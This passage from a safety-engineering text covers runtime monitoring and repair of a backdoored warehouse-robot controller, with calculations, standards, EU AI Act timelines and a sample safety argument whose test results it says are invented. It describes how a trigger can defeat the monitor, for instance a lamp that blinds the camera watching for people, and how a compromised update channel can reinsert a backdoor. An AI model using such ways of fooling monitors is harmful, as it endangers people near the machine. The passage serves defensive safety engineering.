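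The threshold has to leave time to react and brake. Suppose the warehouse robot must never come within 20 cm of an obstacle and normally drives at 0.6 m/s. If the monitor takes one 0.2-second step to react and the robot brakes at 1 m/s², the robot travels 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6² / (2 × 1) = 0.30 m, or 30 cm, before it stops. The monitor therefore has to act when the obstacle is at least 50 cm away.

The speed-up attack would defeat this monitor. The multiplier of 10 applies whenever the robot is inside the trigger square, which presumably includes the moment it leaves the charger. With a goal 3 metres straight ahead, the geometric controller commands 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 m/s, and the attack turns this into 6 m/s. A real robot's motors probably couldn't reach that speed, but a robot that did would need 1.2 + 18 = 19.2 metres to stop. Checking the wheel commands before they reach the motors makes more sense,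 because it would prevent the excessive speed. ASTM permits monitoring the commands, the machine's behaviour or both.

A monitor that checks only for danger would not detect the stopping attack, because a robot standing still is safe. The operator could add a rule that switches to the geometric controller if the robot has a goal to reach but has moved less than 1 cm in five seconds. The geometric controller should then complete the docking run. If the monitor returned control to the network while the robot was still inside the trigger square, the robot would stop again at once. ASTM advises designers to prevent such frequent switching.

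Runtime assurance protects the machine only where the monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can deal with it:

coverage = (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each F is the set of conditions in which engineers have shown that one fallback works, and each M is the set in which they have shown that one monitor works. ASTM requires designers to calculate this set and keep the system inside it. The geometric controller drives straight at its goal and ignores obstacles, so it is a valid fallback only where the path is clear. Elsewhere the robot needs a second fallback, such as braking.

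Drawing the boundary too cautiously is also a problem, because the fallback then takes over when it doesn't need to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) addresses this by working out the fallback's safe region during operation, to suit the current context. The experiments included a real platform whose learned controller was trained by behavioural cloning, as the warehouse robot's network was.

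### When two failure rates can be multiplied

Suppose a repaired controller still fails in 2% of its encounters with the trigger, and its monitor misses one dangerous failure in 1,000. If the two are independent, the chance that an encounter ends in a failure nobody stops is

0.02 × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁵

or one in 50,000. This is a tenth of the earlier limit for a rare accidental trigger, 2 × 10⁻⁴, which the controller alone would exceed a hundredfold.

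But the general formula is

P(failure and miss) = P(failure) × P(miss, given a failure)

and the second factor is the monitor's miss rate in exactly those encounters where the controller fails. A miss rate measured on ordinary faults, such as a slipping wheel or a noisy sensor, may be quite different. Imagine that the trigger is a bright lamp shining into the robot's camera, and that the monitor uses the same camera to look for people. Whenever the lamp activates the backdoor, it also blinds the monitor. The miss rate given a failure is then 1, and the combined rate is back at 2%, a thousand times the calculated value.

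The overlap may also be partial. If the trigger disables the monitor in a share c of the failures, then

combined rate = 0.02 × (c + (1 − c) × 0.001)

| Share of failures in which the trigger also disables the monitor | Combined rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 100% | 2 × 10⁻² |

To keep the rate within 2 × 10⁻⁴, c must be at most about 0.9%. At 1%, a better monitor would hardly help, because even one that never missed an ordinary fault would leave the rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴.

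For a known trigger, the tester can measure the second factor directly by connecting the monitor to the unrepaired controller, which fails nearly every time it is triggered. If the monitor catches all of 3,000 independent failures, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of 0.001 on its miss rate. The repaired controller would need about 150,000 triggered trials to produce that many failures. The failures that survive a repair may differ from the original ones, so the tester should also test the monitor on any failures found in the repaired controller's trials.

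If an attacker can choose the trigger, there may be no sensible value of c. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, observes that existing runtime assurance guarantees assume the monitor makes either no errors or random errors at a known rate, and that an attacker's interference has no rate. The paper concerns mobile phone networks, where many of the monitor's measurements come from handsets. An attacker there doesn't need to forge anything, because a phone can truthfully report a condition that its owner created on purpose. Authenticating the phone's messages therefore doesn't help. The bright lamp is similar, because the camera correctly records the glare.

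Al-Eryani gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a monitor to be able to keep the system safe when an attacker can falsify any q of the measurements. No matter which 2q measurements are deleted, the remaining ones must still determine the safety-relevant quantity. This result assumes that the measurements are otherwise free of noise and that the monitor intervenes only after the state has left its permitted region.

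Distance sensors show why the number is 2q. If one sensor reads 20 cm and another reads 2 metres, the monitor can't tell which one the attacker has falsified. It must either brake for an obstacle that may not be there or risk a collision, and more computing power doesn't help. With three sensors, the two that haven't been falsified agree, so the monitor can ignore the third. A monitor with only two sensors can brake whenever either reading is dangerous, but then the attacker can stop the robot at will.

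Al-Eryani also found that a few measurements that the attacker can't reach can help a great deal. In the example network, three trusted counters inside the base station were enough to raise the number of falsified measurements the monitor could tolerate from two to six, the total number of untrusted measurements. The paper is a recent preprint by one author, and these numbers come from one small network model, but the argument with the two distance sensors holds for any machine.

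For the warehouse robot, the doubtful measurement is its position. Younesi and colleagues assume that the robot estimates its position from its own movements and corrects the accumulated error when it reaches the charger, so the estimate is least accurate just before docking. A monitor that relies on this estimate has to allow for some drift, and with a tolerance of 10 cm it would count a robot that had stopped 9 cm short as docked. Current flowing into the battery is a better signal because it doesn't depend on the position estimate.

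The controller and monitor can also fail together if their software comes from the same supplier or through the same update channel, because an attacker who compromises either source could alter both. The operator should therefore run the monitor on separate hardware with its own update channel. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor, so that the two share fewer faults.

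### What standards and the law require

Security standards rate attacks by difficulty rather than frequency. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, engineers list the ways someone could attack a component and can rate each by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it would take. They combine this rating with the severity of the result to get a risk level, then decide whether to reduce the risk or accept it. The airworthiness security documents DO-326A and DO-356A (ED-202A and ED-203A in Europe) take a broadly similar approach.

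It is therefore not obvious how to use a residual ASR of 2% in these assessments. A repair affects them only to the extent that it makes the attack harder. If attackers can practise on their own vehicle, cutting the ASR from 96% to 2% might add only a few days' work, and the feasibility rating might not change.

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but carmakers commonly use it to meet UN Regulation 155, which requires a cybersecurity management system before new car models can be approved in the EU and many other countries. EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes have covered deliberate electronic interference since 2020, and EASA recognises the airworthiness security documents as a way to comply.

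Several other documents deal specifically with learned components. ISO/PAS 8800 covers road vehicles, ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers safety functions in general, and UL 4600 covers autonomous products. In aviation, EASA has published a concept paper on machine learning, and SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. None of these is binding in itself, and none gives an acceptable residual rate for a repaired backdoor.

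| Document | Status | Bearing on poisoned data or models |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification published in 2024, a step below a full standard | Requires control over data sets, but leaves deliberate attacks mainly to security standards |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Report published in 2024, with no requirements; a successor, TS 22440, has been in preparation | Discusses attacks on models, and conventional safety functions that supervise a learned one |
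| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, third edition 2023 | Requires a safety case that deals with training data and security, but sets no pass mark |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance, second issue 2024; EASA proposed more formal provisions in 2025 | Expects applicants to identify security threats specific to machine learning, including threats to data sets |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Still a draft in 2025 | Deals with the development process, including the management of training data |

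Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have measures against data poisoning and model poisoning, among other attacks. The level of protection must be "appropriate", but the article doesn't specify a number. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that providers don't have to eliminate every risk, but any remaining risk must be acceptable.

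They also point out that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental faults but only "resilient" to attacks. This suggests a slightly lower standard for attacks, perhaps because providers have less control over them. The limits calculated earlier imply that the standard for attacks should be higher, since a deliberate trigger calls for a far lower residual rate than an accidental one.

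These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in certain listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under certain product-safety laws. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* includes critical infrastructure among the listed uses, so the earlier date would probably apply to a learned controller that acts as a safety component in a power or water plant.

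Besides changing the date, the regulation moved machinery to a part of the Act's annex where Article 15 does not apply directly. It also required the European Commission to write matching requirements into the separate Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* stresses that the requirements have not been dropped, but that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For now, the maker of a warehouse robot can't know exactly what the EU will require for a repaired controller. Similarly, the Commission takes the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules.

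A repair may also affect a controller's legal position. If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling units of the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly after that date, all the requirements apply, including the conformity assessment. It is unclear whether a new set of weights counts as a significant change, so a provider planning a repair should get legal advice before the date passes.

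### Repair, retrain, replace or restrict

Fine-tuning or pruning a network to remove a trojan may take only minutes, but showing that the removal worked takes much more effort. Comparisons with the alternatives should be based on that effort.

For the warehouse robot, the comparison clearly favours retraining. The original training set of about 100,000 entries, one every 0.2 seconds, covers less than six hours of driving, and a simulator can generate it in minutes. Younesi and colleagues trained their network for 300 passes over the data, which takes roughly 2 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations, or a few minutes on a laptop. Running 15,000 triggered trials on the real robot would take 250 hours at one a minute. The retuning test would then need 19 clean networks to compare with the repaired one, and the operator could use any of them instead.

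The new network also needs testing. Retraining alone would not stop this attacker, because a compromised update server could attach the second network to the new controller as easily as to the old one.

The operator should therefore inspect the file installed on the robot. Counting its parameters would reveal the second network. To detect subtler changes, the operator can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file right after training and compare it with that of the installed file.

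Replacing the network is even simpler in this case, because the operator can run the geometric controller instead. The network might still be worth keeping if the company plans to add a camera or other inputs that the geometric formula can't handle.

Restricting operation can serve as a stopgap. The known trigger is a place, so the site could move the charger and fence off the old square on the day someone discovers the attack. This doesn't protect against other squares the network might respond to, so the restriction should last only until the new controller is ready.

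The buyer of a large pretrained robot model has neither the original training data nor the money to repeat the training. A different downloaded model could also have a backdoor. The probability is unknown, although it would be lower if the supplier had better control over its data. Repair is usually affordable, but the INFUSE attack kept most of its effect after clean fine-tuning, and there is no proof method for models of this size. The buyer should still repair the model, but rely mainly on restrictions.

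An operator can calculate how strict these need to be by assuming that the repair achieved nothing. If every encounter with the trigger ends in failure, the earlier budget of 10⁻⁸ harmful events per hour requires

exposure rate × probability of harm given failure ≤ 10⁻⁸

Suppose a fence keeps people away from the robot arm in all but one of every 10,000 controller failures. If the trigger is an unusual object that appears once in 10,000 hours, multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻⁸ per hour, which just meets the limit. If the trigger is a mug left on the bench every ten hours, the result is 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times too high. The operator would then also have to keep the bench clear, or slow the arm enough that a collision did no harm.

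Some controllers, such as a car company's own camera-driven network, fall between these two cases. The company can retrain the network, but retraining is expensive and helps only if the company can trust the data. If the poisoned examples came from one identifiable supplier, retraining without that supplier's data is probably the better choice. If nobody knows where they came from, the new network may learn the same backdoor, and the company would have paid for the training without knowing whether the backdoor is gone.

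### A safety argument for the warehouse robot

A safety argument consists of the operator's claims, the evidence for them and the ways they might be wrong. The example below is for a warehouse robot with a retrained network and a speed limiter built into its motor drives. The test results are invented.

The argument covers injuries caused by a surge in speed at the charger. The limit calculated earlier for this case is 4 × 10⁻⁶ uncontrolled surges per charging stop.

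| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The installed network contains nothing from the old one | The operator trained it from random weights on new data from the geometric controller. The parameter count and the file's fingerprint match. | Someone may have tampered with the training software, the simulator or the compiler. |
| The network seldom surges at the charger | In 15,000 simulated stops, each with an arrival and a departure, there were no surges, so the rate is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴. | The simulator has no wheel slip or sensor noise, and a very narrow trigger could have escaped the test. |
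| The limiter keeps any surge to 0.3 m/s | It stopped all of 3,000 excessive commands, so at most 0.001 get through. | A robot at 0.3 m/s can still trap a foot. |
| The network and the limiter do not fail from the same cause | The limiter uses only the wheel commands and wheel sensors, runs on its own processor and has a separate update channel. | Both come from the same supplier, where one insider might reach both. |

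If the last claim holds, the rate of uncontrolled surges is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per stop, a twentieth of the limit. (Each of the two upper limits has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%.) If the last claim is wrong and every surge gets past the limiter, the rate could be as high as 2 × 10⁻⁴, fifty times the limit. The rate stays within the limit if up to about 1.9% of surges share a common cause with a limiter failure.

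The operator should therefore spend any remaining money on separating the limiter from the network, for example by buying the limiter from another company. Doing more docking runs instead would be slow. Without the limiter, the operator would need 750,000 stops with no surge, which would take the real robot about 520 days at one stop a minute.

The argument applies to one file on one type of robot in one building. The operator should write down in advance what would reopen the decision:

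- Any change to the weights, however small, including an update from the supplier.
- New training data, including the robot's own logs.
- A deviation nobody can explain, such as a robot that stops short of the charger, or any intervention by the limiter.
- A change in the surroundings that affects exposure or harm, such as more frequent charging or a new footpath past the charger.
- News of a backdoor in another product that shares a supplier or a development tool with the robot.

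Until someone resolves the matter, the robot should run on the geometric controller. An unexplained deviation is the condition a busy site is most likely to ignore, because the stopping attack looks like an ordinary docking fault. The site could require staff to log every missed docking and find a physical cause, such as a dirty contact, before the robot returns to the learned controller.

ASTM is more relaxed about updates, and lists as a benefit of runtime assurance that developers can upgrade the unverified controller after certification with few changes to the approval. This makes sense when the safety claim depends only on the monitor and the fallback, but the warehouse robot's safety argument also depends on the network. If the network surged at every stop, a limiter that let through one surge in 1,000 would still leave the robot with 250 times the allowed rate of surges.

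An operator who wanted to update the network freely would have to show that the limiter misses at most four surges in a million. The test would need 750,000 excessive commands without a miss, varied enough to count as separate trials, and would take about 21 hours on a test bench that sends ten commands a second.
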